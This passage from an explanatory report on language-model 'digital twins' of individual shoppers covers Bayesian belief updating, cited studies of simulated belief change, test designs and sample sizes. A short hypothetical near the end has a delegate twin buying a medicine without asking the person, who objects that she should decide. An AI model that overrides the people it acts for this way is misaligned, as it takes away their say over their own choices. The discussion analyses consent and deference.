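When the twin is shopping for Ana, it can simply ask her about anything the record lacks. Whether the question is worth her time depends on how likely the answer is to change the purchase, and by how much. In the earlier example, the store version was worth 15 dollars to her by the twin's beliefs and the brand was worth 9. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the store version's coating upsets her stomach, which she would pay 30 dollars to avoid. Without asking, the twin should still buy the store version, since it is worth 15 − 0.1 × 30 = 12 dollars on average. If it asks, it can buy the brand whenever the coating is a problem:

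0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 9 = 14.4

The answer is worth $2.40 on average. If Ana would pay less than that to avoid the interruption, the twin should ask her. If the chance of a bad reaction were only 1%, the answer would be worth 24 cents, and she would probably prefer not to be interrupted.

A forecaster has to be more careful, because a question can reveal the fact it asks about. If the forecaster asked Ana, "Did you know that both boxes contain the same ingredient?", she would learn what the forecaster needs her not to know. Asking how likely she thinks each box is to cure her headache reveals much less, but it might still lead her to read the packets, and the forecaster's record of her beliefs would then be out of date.

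## Does the match last when the person learns something new?

Ana might also read the packets without anyone asking her about them, or hear about store-brand medicines from a friend. Her beliefs would then change, and a twin that had always chosen as she did could start choosing differently from her, even if it received the same news.

### How the same news can separate a matched pair

Carla, another shopper, has the same values as Ana, so she too buys the store version only if she thinks it has more than a 0.6 chance of working. She puts that chance at 0.2, and her twin puts it at 0.5. Both buy the brand, so a builder who looked only at their purchases would find a perfect match.

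Bayes' rule gives the probability someone should have after seeing new evidence. It is simplest to state in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the fact holds than if it doesn't. Suppose a consumer magazine recommends 80% of painkillers that work and 20% of those that don't, and it recommends the store version. The ratio is 80/20 = 4. Carla's odds rise from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.5. Her twin's odds rise from 1 to 4, a probability of 0.8. The twin now buys the store version, while Carla still buys the brand.

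| Likelihood ratio of the news | Carla's probability | Twin's probability | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0.20 | 0.50 | both buy the brand |
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.55 | both buy the brand |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | only the twin switches |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.91 | both switch |

A probability of 0.6 equals odds of 1.5. The twin reaches those odds after news with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but Carla needs a ratio of 6. News with a ratio between 1.5 and 6 therefore takes the twin above 0.6 but leaves Carla below it. The twin's odds remain four times Carla's however much news they both receive.

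News can also improve a match. If the model learned about the magazine's recommendation in training, its 0.5 may already reflect that. When Carla learns of the recommendation, she moves up to 0.5, and the twin should stay there. However, a prompt that presents the recommendation as news might lead the twin to count it twice.

People don't always follow Bayes' rule, either. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe several alternatives. One of them, Grether's model, raises each part of the rule to a power:

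new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

If both powers are 1, this is Bayes' rule. Someone with a β below 1 reacts too weakly to evidence. Suppose Carla and her twin both started at 0.4, but the twin followed Bayes' rule while Carla had an α of 1 and a β of 0.5. The magazine would move the twin to 0.73 and Carla only to 0.57. They would buy different boxes even though they started with the same values and the same belief.

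Cheng and colleagues gave models evidence from old London criminal trials and told them to update their beliefs using a particular equation. Large models could roughly do this, but small ones needed extra training. A builder could therefore put Carla's α and β in her twin's prompt, but would first have to estimate them from how she responds to evidence.

The twin must also judge the strength of the evidence as Carla does. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that in one scenario, people's final probabilities matched those that Bayes' rule gives from their own starting probabilities and their own judgements of the evidence. Two language models behaved similarly. But in another scenario, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, because it gave the evidence zero probability if the claim was false. A twin that did this would become certain of the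 claim whatever its starting probability. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), by contrast, every model changed its probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires, though larger models followed the rule more closely.

### Predicting how people respond to arguments

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models one to one with 391 people in the UK. Participants rated statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For each topic, they then read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. The researchers call the ratings beliefs, although a view on whether everyone should receive a basic income is an attitude.

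Each model received one person's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, along with the comments that person had read. It then predicted the second rating and the ranking. The researchers measured the average difference between people's ratings and the model's, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. They also measured the average size of the errors, regardless of direction.

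| Model | Average difference | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama had a clear bias in one direction after correction for the number of tests. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest errors, so it would be a poor twin for any one person.

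The models also shared three biases. They generally predicted too many neutral ratings and too few strong ones. They changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by a single point, whereas people moved further when they did change. Their rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to those of the people they were playing. The rank correlation is the number of pairs of comments that person and model put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total. It averaged between −0.04 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship.

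People disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, but each model tended to favour the same comments no matter whom it was simulating. So if a friend gave Carla three reasons to trust store brands, her twin might be persuaded by one she found weak.

The wording of the statement also affected some models more than it affected people. Gemini's average support fell by 0.54 points after the comments when the statement favoured a basic income, but by only 0.05 when the statement opposed one. People's support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively.

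All these predictions started from people's real first ratings. When the models had to predict the first rating from the other information, all six produced too few strong opinions, and their second ratings then differed systematically from people's. In the three models tested, leaving out demographic and personality details made no consistent difference as long as the real first rating was included.

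A first rating helps partly because many people don't change their minds. A proxy that repeated that rating would be right about all of those people, so a twin has to beat that proxy to show it can predict the effect of news. The models may also have seen the Reddit comments, and people's reactions to them, in training. Pohl and colleagues point out that this would make the predictions look better than they should.

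### Twins that follow the people around them

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They used data from 341 people who each completed three rounds of an experiment about immigration or oil and fuel. In each round, people rated how strongly they believed a statement, from 0 to 4, saw what others thought, and could then change their rating. Twelve open models repeated the experiment as these people's twins, given their demographic details and personality scores.

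To measure social influence, the researchers correlated the gap between a person's first rating and the others' average rating with the person's later change in rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It averaged 0.47 for the six models that answered directly and 0.37 for the six that reasoned first. One small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, had a correlation of −0.02, and the other five reasoning models averaged 0.45. Eleven of the twelve models moved toward the others' ratings more consistently than people did, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them.

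The twins' first ratings also matched people's poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.31 for any model. Reasoning models gave an average first rating of 1.45, compared with 2.25 for people. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at recognising them. If so, the models' own knowledge affected the twins' ratings. A twin that rejects a false claim from the start can't show what would persuade the person it represents to reject it.

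The twins' starting points may also account for some of their apparent conformity. A twin that starts at 0 can only stay there or move up, and the others' average can't be below 0, so the twin can't move away from them.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The most important difference is that Pohl and colleagues gave the models people's real first ratings, while Proma and colleagues had each twin start from its own. When Pohl and colleagues also had their models start from the models' own ratings, all six failed, so the studies agree about that condition.

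The two studies also asked about different things. A twin can use facts from training to judge whether a claim about oil is true, but not to settle whether penalty shootouts are a good way to end a match. Proma and colleagues showed their twins other people's ratings as well as their reasons, which gave the twins a majority to follow, whereas Pohl and colleagues showed their models only arguments. The first team used only open models, some very small, and the second included leading commercial ones. The studies also used different measures, which matters because a model can follow its peers too closely without being biased towards agreeing or disagreeing on average.

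A twin that starts with its person's real opinion can still drift away from that person during a discussion. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four people discussing controversial topics, then gave each twin its person's first opinion and the reasons for it, and had the twins talk to one another. The spread of private opinions within a group, measured by the standard deviation on a six-point scale, fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among twins running on Llama 3.1 8B. One person who strongly distrusted major news organisations still did so in the last round, while the twin wrote that its view had changed and moved to the opposite end of the scale. Fine-tuning the model on other groups' discussions reduced the fall in spread to 0.06, slightly less than among people.

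The twins made larger errors when they read messages from other twins than when they read what people had actually written. Pohl and colleagues warn of this problem, which they call simulation drift. Even if a simulation begins with real opinions, each round builds on the errors of the last.

Twins can also change their answers without any new information. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, switched sides in 8.1% of cases. Simulated people built with several existing methods on a Qwen model switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. On a Gemma model, simulated people switched less often than real people under most methods. Running a twin twice without any news would help show how much of its apparent response to news is noise.

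### False beliefs that disappear at any correction

Ana's response to news would be harder to simulate if she were convinced that store brands contain less of the drug. A pharmacist who explained how regulators check generic medicines might change her mind, but a friend who just said "that's wrong" probably wouldn't. In the experiment on simulated pupils described earlier, Do and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction.

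Suppose a pupil adds ½ and ¼ by adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. The right correction is to explain that the fractions need a common denominator. Do and colleagues compared feedback of this kind with feedback about a different mistake and with a bare statement that the answer was wrong. They scored each model as

score = F(right) − ½ [F(different) + F(bare)]

where each *F* is the share of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer after that kind of feedback. A pupil who switched only after the right explanation would score 1, and one who switched equally often after any feedback would score 0. With the basic prompt, four of the seven models had these results on arithmetic problems:

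| Model | Right explanation | Explanation of a different mistake | Bare statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

Telling the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant did not raise any score above 0.14. Models that solved the problems better unaided tended to score lower. Do and colleagues conclude that any sign of a mistake leads the models to solve the problem again with their own knowledge. In one case, a model corrected its answer using a rule about absolute values that appeared only in the explanation it hadn't received.

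Fine-tuning raised Qwen3 4B's score on arithmetic by 0.555. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 0.09 on a second set of questions, which covered more finely divided misconceptions.

The score assumes that a pupil should keep a wrong answer until someone addresses its cause. But real pupils may sometimes find a mistake when told only that they made one, and the experiment didn't compare the models with pupils who received the same feedback. As *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) argues, only a comparison with real learners can show how far a simulation still differs from them. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison using real maths tutoring conversations. Prompted models did poorly, and fine-tuned ones did much better but were still limited.

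If Ana's twin behaves like these simulated pupils, it will buy what she buys only until someone questions her belief. After her friend's remark, the twin would switch to the store version while Ana kept buying the brand.

### Measuring the person's beliefs again

After Carla reads the magazine, the builder should ask her again how likely each painkiller is to work and replace the old figures in the twin's record. To calculate her new belief instead, the builder would need to know her old probability, how reliable she thinks the magazine is, and whether she read the article at all. Her new answer already reflects all three.

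The builder doesn't need to do this after every piece of news. With Carla at 0.2 and her twin at 0.5, a report with a likelihood ratio below 1.5 wouldn't change either purchase. But weak evidence adds up. Two independent reports, each with a ratio of 1.3, have a combined ratio of 1.69, which would take the twin past the threshold but raise Carla only to 0.30.

Values and general attitudes probably need updating less often. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) found that personas built from people's privacy behaviour in 2014 were out of date nine years later, while attitudes to privacy could be more stable. Personas from 2019 still predicted overall patterns in 2023 well. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch people's answers from before 2023 to predict their later answers to other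 questions. The predictions matched the overall pattern of answers best on subjects tied to stable traits and values, and less well where answers depended on experience or circumstances.

Some systems update the record automatically. The system in *From Learner Behavior to Reusable Skills for Effective and Efficient Learner Simulation* (2026) revises its description of a learner whenever that learner answers more questions. *KnowSim* (2026) tracks what a simulated user has learned during a conversation, but notes that it is still difficult to work out what a particular person knows at the start. Neither record would show that Carla had read a magazine at the dentist's unless something she later said or did revealed it.

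Before an important purchase, a delegate can ask Carla whether she has heard anything new about the options. A forecaster who worries that asking her will change what she buys can ask a random sample of similar customers instead. Their answers would show how much the news has affected people like Carla on average, but not whether Carla has heard it.

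## How can a digital twin be tested on decisions that depend on what the person knows?

Suppose a builder has added Ana's beliefs about painkillers to her twin's record and wants to know whether the twin now shops as she does. An ordinary survey won't show this, because few of its questions depend on a fact that Ana lacks. The builder needs a set of decisions that depend on what Ana knows, and a way to tell whether the missing fact is why Ana and her twin disagree. No published evaluation appears to include the full test, although several from 2025 and 2026 include parts of it.

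### Choosing decisions that a fact could change

Every test decision needs a named fact that could change it. For the painkillers, the fact is that both contain the same active ingredient. Someone with Ana's values switches to the store version once their probability estimate reaches 0.6, so the fact will change purchases only if it raises some people's estimates from below 0.6 to above it. To choose products, a researcher can run a small pilot, tell half the participants each fact, and keep the products for which this changes purchases.

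Some of the facts that participants learn should favour the more expensive product. For example, they might learn that a cheap bicycle lock springs open when someone hits it with a hammer. If every fact favoured the cheaper product, a twin that always bought the cheapest one would look perfectly informed.

The researcher also needs control decisions that the fact could not change, such as whether to buy the brand as tablets or capsules. In the purchase records described earlier, health professionals and other shoppers made similar choices between tablets and other forms. If hearing about ingredients changes this choice too, the message did more than supply a fact, perhaps by making people think harder about everything they bought. The control decisions should be as close as the test decisions, because otherwise a twin that predicts all close decisions poorly would appear to have a problem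 specifically with knowledge.

Participants' choices should also have real consequences. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, argue that people can give idealised answers in attitude surveys because they face no real budget. Their study compared models with 522 Koreans who said what they would pay for a concert and an art exhibition, but both events were hypothetical. A researcher could instead give each participant 10 dollars and carry out one of their choices, picked at random.

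### The order of the test

1. On the first visit, participants make all the choices with only the information a shop would show them.
2. They rate outcomes such as quick relief, saving 6 dollars and avoiding an upset stomach, in questions that name no product.
3. They say how likely each product is to work. The list mixes the test products with many others.
4. Two weeks later, the researcher tells a random half of them the fact. The other half read an equally long fact that has no bearing on the choice, such as where the maker has its head office.
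5. Everyone makes the choices again, then states the probabilities again.
6. The twins, which have the first-visit ratings but not the first-visit choices, predict the second-visit choices.

People make their choices before answering questions about their beliefs, because those questions could make them wonder whether the store version works. One half reads the irrelevant fact so that reading a message can't by itself explain a difference between the halves.

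The researcher should tell the fact to half of the people who already know it and half of the people who don't. Hearing it should not change what the first group buys. If it does, the message is probably working as a reminder or a hint about what the researcher wants.

The second set of probabilities shows whether people believed what they read. The second set of choices from the half who weren't given the information shows how often people change their minds for no particular reason.

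### Building twins that differ in one respect

The test compares two twins of each person, and both get the same information about the person's background and values. The belief-matched twin also gets the probabilities that the person stated on the first visit. The unrestricted twin uses whatever the model knows, and should get the person's answers to some unrelated questions so that the two prompts are equally long.

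*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* reports an experiment with 100 respondents and two small GPT-5.4 models, in which adding a profile of what someone values raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The profile also made the prompt longer, so the gain could have come from having more relevant information of any kind. The experiment can't show how much the person's knowledge contributed, because every comparison included the background profile, which covers what the person knows and believes.

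Each twin should get the same version of the survey as its person, including any message about ingredients or the head office. Peng and colleagues did this in their mega-study, in which the survey questions varied at random between participants. On the second visit, Ana either hears the fact or doesn't, but her twin can make the choice once with the fact and once without it, which gives a prediction of how the fact would affect her choice. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used twins in this way for two experiments on default options with 600 people each.

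If a twin makes several choices in one conversation, an early mistake can affect the later ones. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with the person's real ones. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting whether someone would attend a concert at a price of their own choosing rose from 57% to 71%. In a test of knowledge, though, those real answers might reveal what the person knows, so starting a new conversation for each choice is safer.

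Two simpler predictors are worth scoring alongside the twins: a twin built from demographic facts alone, and a rule that repeats the person's first choice. In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) used a similar no-change baseline to judge how well 13 language models predicted the finances and expectations of American households. Most models beat it on amounts and categories, but none did on the probabilities that people stated, partly because 26.9% of the answers in the main probability tasks exactly repeated the household's previous answer. In the painkiller test, repeating the first choice should work well for people who hear nothing relevant and badly for people who change their minds because of the fact.

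### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 200 people take part and half of them already know that the painkillers share an ingredient. Before the researcher tells anyone this fact, the unrestricted twin agrees with 85% of those who know it and 55% of those who don't, so it agrees with 70% overall. The researcher then tells the fact to a random 50 of the 100 people who don't know it.

| Group | People | Agreement with the unrestricted twin |
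|---|---|---|
| Already knew the fact | 100 | 85% |
| Didn't know, not told | 50 | 55% |
| Didn't know, told | 50 | 80% |

Telling people the fact raised their agreement with the twin by 25 percentage points. So the difference in knowledge accounted for 25 points of the disagreement among people who lacked the fact.

It is tempting to skip the experiment and subtract 55 from 85, which gives 30 points. But people who know about ingredients may also be thriftier or better educated, which could make them easier for a twin to predict. Averaged over all the outcomes in the mega-study, Peng and colleagues' twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education. The gap between the two groups is therefore a sum:

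85 − 55 = (80 − 55) + (85 − 80)

The first bracket is the effect of hearing the fact. The second is the difference that remains when both groups know it, which could reflect thrift, education or chance.

The first bracket is trustworthy because the 50 people who heard the fact were selected at random, so on average they resembled the 50 who didn't, even in traits that nobody measured. If hearing the fact had raised agreement only from 55% to 56%, the gap between knowers and non-knowers would still have been 30 points, but ignorance of the ingredient would have explained hardly any of it. Instead, people who didn't know about the ingredient might have been buying the brand out of habit.

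The 25 points are also a net figure. The result would be the same if the fact brought 30 in every 100 people into agreement with the twin and put five off the store version, perhaps because they resented being lectured.

Now suppose the belief-matched twin agrees with 75% of the people who neither knew the fact nor heard it. Giving the model their beliefs has recovered 20 of the 25 points. If agreement had stayed at 55%, either the twin was not using the stated beliefs or the questions had measured them badly. The researcher should also check the people who heard the fact. If a belief-matched twin agreed with only 60% of them, it might still be using beliefs that its person had given up.

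### Controlling what the twin knows as well

The test so far randomises only what people know, because the model can't lose a fact from its training. With a product made for the experiment, the researcher can control both sides. Suppose that the product is a new tablet that dissolves in four minutes, when most take 20. No model has read about it, so the researcher can give this fact to the person, to the twin, to both or to neither. The agreement figures might look like this (they are invented too):

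| | Twin doesn't have the fact | Twin has the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Person doesn't have it | 76% | 54% |
| Person has it | 58% | 80% |

Agreement averages 78% when the person and the twin have the same information and 56% when they don't, so the mismatch lowers agreement by 22 points. Unlike the ingredient test, this version also tests the case where the person knows more than the twin.

In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) used a training cutoff to control what a model knew. Their version of GPT-3.5 finished training in September 2021, before British inflation surged. They put recent price rises in the prompt and asked the model to answer a Bank of England survey as particular kinds of people. They also quizzed it about later events to check that it had no other information about the surge. The model's answers matched the survey's overall results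 fairly well over short horizons, but matched individual respondents' answers only weakly.

A new product can't replace the familiar painkillers in the test, because a model may be better at setting aside a fact from the prompt, which it can identify as a separate item, than one it learned in training.

### What to measure

An unrestricted twin that bought the store version for everybody would produce every figure in the 200-person example, because agreement would equal the share of people who bought the store version (85%, 55% and 80%). Such a twin would have captured nothing about any individual. Reporting agreement separately for each knowledge group is necessary to find the effect of the fact, but it can't show whether the twin distinguishes one person from another.

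The correlation across people can show this. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain the difference by imagining that someone shuffles the twins' answers and hands them out to the wrong people. The averages stay the same, and so does the average effect of an experiment, but the correlation disappears. If 55% of people and 55% of twins buy the store version, shuffled twins still agree with people about half the time:

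0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505

Wang and colleagues recreated 12 behavioural studies with digital twins and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

A digital twin may go wrong by giving the typical answer for a certain kind of person, as two models did in Suchecki and Florès's *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). The models answered 15 attitude questions as 14,000 Europeans, using each person's background and values. Suchecki and Florès then estimated the average answer of people with each profile. The models' answers had correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 with that average, while the real people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with it. The models' correlations with the answers of the individuals they were meant to represent were only 0.28 and 0.26. Running the models repeatedly didn't help much, because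 the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation in people's answers that their profiles left unexplained.

The researcher should also compare how much the fact changes people's choices with how much it changes their twins' choices. In the example, suppose that among people who lacked the fact, 55% buy the store version when they aren't told it and 80% do when they are, a rise of 25 points. An unrestricted twin that always buys the store version would not change. A belief-matched twin might go from 50% to 95%, a rise of 45 points, which would mean that it responds more strongly to the fact than people do. A company using that twin to forecast the results of an advertising campaign about ingredients would overestimate how many new customers it would gain.

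Even if the twins' change were exactly 25 points, they might have predicted switches for the wrong people. The two visits allow a rough check. If 10% of the untold group and 35% of the told group switch products, most of the switchers in the told group probably switched because of the fact. The twins should have predicted switches more often for these switchers than for the people in the told group who kept buying the same product.

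The untold group's two sets of choices provide a yardstick for all of this, since nobody can expect a twin to predict a person who often changes her mind. But a person's own consistency isn't an upper limit on agreement. Suppose that Ana buys the brand 73% of the time, as in the earlier example of inconsistent choice. Two of her shopping trips will match with a probability of

0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61

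A twin that always predicts the brand will be right 73% of the time, so it matches Ana's choices more often than her own repeated choices match each other. Dividing agreement by retest consistency could give this twin a score of 120%, even though it never predicts that she will buy the store version. A report should give agreement and retest consistency separately, with the demographic twin's score beside them. If the demographic twin does as well as the others, the personal record adds nothing to the prediction.

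### How many people the test needs

For a comparison between two groups with agreement rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard formula gives the number of people required in each:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 55% to 65%, each group needs about 370 people. If half of recruits already know the fact, the researcher must start with about 1,500 people to find the 740 who don't. Toubia and colleagues recruited a panel of 2,058 people, so a study of this size is feasible.

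By the same formula, detecting the 25-point rise in the example takes 51 people per group, about as many as the example had. With groups that size, the 95% interval still runs from roughly 7 to 43 points, so a study of 200 people can show that knowledge matters but can't measure the effect precisely.

A researcher who worries that asking about beliefs will change people's choices could skip those questions and tell the fact to half of all participants. But the people who already know it would dilute the effect. A 10-point rise among those who don't would raise overall agreement by only 5 points, from 70% to 75%, and detecting that takes about 1,250 people per group, or 2,500 in all. The researcher would also have no measured beliefs to give the belief-matched twin.

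Comparing the two twins with each other takes fewer people, because both twins predict the same participants' choices. If exactly one twin is right for 30% of the participants, about 230 people are enough to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in how often the twins are right.

Collecting several choices per person also reduces the number of participants needed, though not in proportion to the number of choices. Suppose each participant makes five choices, and the twin's success on one of a person's choices has a correlation of 0.2 with its success on another. The five choices then contain as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8 independent ones, and the 370 people needed per group fall to about 130. The number of products matters too, because people's choices of painkillers reveal little about their choices of bicycle locks, however many people take part. Lee and colleagues treated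 each product or organisation, rather than each rating, as a unit in their analysis because ratings of the same item resemble one another.

### Mistakes that would spoil the test

Asking people about a fact can teach it to them, as in the fees study, which showed people the correct definitions. Asking for probabilities is safer, but it may still prompt participants to read the packets at home. If many do, the untold group's probabilities will rise between the visits. The researcher can also recruit a few people for the second visit only. If they choose differently from the untold group, the first visit has influenced people's purchases.

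Famous experiments are poor tests because their results may be in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Newly written products and newly published data reduce this risk. Huang and colleagues set aside all survey data released after 16 February 2026, which could not have been in the training data of most of their models, and found that the models did as well on it as on the earlier data. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* addresses a related problem by testing its method on people and products not used to develop it.

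A twin's statement that it doesn't know something is weak evidence. Lee and colleagues' personas always denied knowing the items they had supposedly never heard of, but still rated the good ones above invented ones. A better test is to change the belief in the twin's prompt and see what it buys. If the builder raises Ana's stated probability for the store version from 0.1 to 0.9 in small steps, the twin should switch from the brand at around 0.6. A twin that buys the store version at every step isn't using her belief, and one that switches at 0.3 may be mixing in the model's own. This test follows Yuan and colleagues' standard for simulated students, which is that their mistakes should result from the limits the builder has specified. The builder can also tell the twin "that's wrong" without giving a reason and see whether it keeps its belief. Do and colleagues found that simulated pupils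 often abandon a false belief at any hint of a mistake.

Writing a belief into a prompt can have side effects. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations between people and their twins on questions that varied from one participant to the next. They connect this with earlier evidence that language models struggle to treat a change in the prompt as arbitrary. A twin told that Ana doesn't know the ingredients might infer that she is careless with money or has little education, and change its other answers. The builder can check for this by running another version of the twin with a prompt stating that Ana doesn't know where the maker's head office is. If that also makes the twin buy the brand more often, the effect doesn't come from her not knowing the ingredients.

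Pooling different decisions can hide errors that point in opposite directions. If hearing the facts raises agreement by 25 points for painkillers and lowers it by 25 for bicycle locks, the average effect is zero. Lee and colleagues' ratings of unfavourable items cancelled out similarly, and Pohl and colleagues found differences for particular topics and sets of comments that disappeared in the total. The overall result also depends on how much weight each task gets. In *Structuring Survey Histories*, pricing questions made up a third of the overall score, although they were one of 17 tasks. When the researchers weighted every task equally, the new profiles' overall advantage over the full transcript remained statistically significant for only one of the two models. A researcher should therefore report the result for each product, and decide how to combine the results before seeing any data.

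*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) recommends that researchers name the level at which they compared twins with people, because a twin can pass at one level and fail at another. In the painkiller test, for example, "the twins responded correctly to the fact" could mean either that the store's total sales rose by the right amount or that the right people switched.

### How close existing evaluations come

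Some evaluations vary what simulated people know but don't match those people to real individuals. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) invited personas to a survey, adding a detailed promise of confidentiality for some, and recorded whether they accepted. The personas had only an age, sex, education and income, and the researchers compared results for the simulated population as a whole. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that shows every version of a product or message to every group of personas and requires that instructions contain only what the intended user could reasonably know. The researchers had no matching human answers, and they present their findings as hypotheses to test on people.

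Other studies match twins to individuals but don't vary what either knows. The two experiments in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction* come close in design, since they randomly assigned people to one of two conditions and ran every twin under both. But the conditions differed in which option was the default, and the twins' estimates of the default's effect were badly biased. The published benchmark based on Toubia and colleagues' panel only tests how well a model predicts answers it wasn't given.

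HouseholdBench includes tasks in which households receive new information, and it compares each prediction with what that household reported. The leading models did well on the group of tasks that covers new information, policy changes and shocks such as losing a job. The best, Fable 5.1, made errors 13.6% smaller than those of the no-change baseline when predicting amounts. But every prompt also contained recent figures for economic growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, whether or not the household knew them. The benchmark therefore can't show how many of a model's errors come from information the household didn't have.

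The study by Pohl and colleagues probably comes closest to a full test. The researchers gave each twin the same comments its person had read, and ran the models both with and without that person's real first opinion. To complete the test, researchers would need to give some participants comments unrelated to the topic, measure beliefs separately from attitudes, and replace the ratings with choices that a fact could change.

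## Would the person accept the choices of a better-informed delegate?

Passing every part of that test would show that the twin can predict what Ana buys, but not which painkiller it should buy if she lets it do her shopping. The twin believes the store version would leave her better off, but Ana may still object to that choice.

### Three objections to the same purchase

Ana might object only because she doesn't know why the twin chose that box. She finds the store version of a painkiller, which she has never trusted, in her shopping bag and wants to send it back. After the twin tells her about the ingredient, her probability that it works rises above 0.6, and she keeps it.

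She might instead hear the fact and not believe it. If she takes "same active ingredient" for a sales trick, her probability may rise only from 0.5 to 0.55. The store version is worth 8 dollars to her and the brand is still worth 9, so she wants the brand. Repeating the fact is unlikely to help. She may also be right to doubt it, if her doubt comes from a bad reaction that the twin has no record of.

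Or Ana might believe the tablets work and be glad of the 6 dollars, but still object that the twin didn't ask her. She thinks she should decide which medicines she takes. More facts about painkillers wouldn't resolve this objection, because she and the twin now agree about them. If she would give up more than 6 dollars to have the final say, the purchase left her worse off even if the twin was right about the tablets, and the twin had her values wrong. She may also refuse to weigh the final say against money, and think the twin had no right to decide for her however much it saved.

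A researcher could tell these objections apart by offering Ana a free exchange, first without any explanation and again after telling her about the ingredient. The probability she states after the second offer would show whether she believed what she was told. The researcher could then ask her whether the twin may make the next purchase of this kind on its own. The researcher should do all of this before Ana takes a tablet, because if it cured her headache, the purchase would seem wise even if it was only lucky.

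### What it takes to hand over every decision

Ana can avoid these arguments by deciding in advance which choices to hand over. Philosophers have worked out what she would have to think of the twin to hand over all of them. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision using the expert's opinions instead of one's own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

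They show that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. Let *X* be any uncertain quantity and *t* any number. If all Ana learns is that the twin expects *X* to be at least *t*, she must then expect it to be at least *t* too:

E_Ana[X | E_twin(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies this theorem to AI systems. A person who has the same values as an AI system and faces the same decisions should be willing to hand over every decision to it if and only if they totally trust its beliefs.

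If Ana totally trusts a twin with her values, she expects to lose nothing by letting it choose between the store version and the brand. Let *X* be how much more the store version is worth to her than the brand. The twin buys the store version when it expects *X* to be at least 0. Given total trust, learning that the twin bought the store version is enough for Ana to expect *X* to be at least 0 too. Applying the total trust condition to −*X* shows that if the twin buys the brand, she expects the brand to be at least as good as the store version.

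Suppose the condition fails. When Ana learns that the twin expects a gamble to pay at least 5 dollars, she expects it to pay only 2. If the choice is between the gamble and 5 dollars in cash, the twin will take the gamble when Ana, knowing what the twin expects, would rather have the cash. She should therefore make that choice herself. One such failure is enough to mean that she shouldn't hand every decision to the twin.

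Total trust is demanding because it has to hold for every quantity. People rarely trust anyone that completely, and they don't need to. Dorst and colleagues point out that you defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They call this local deference, which covers only decisions whose outcomes depend on a particular question.

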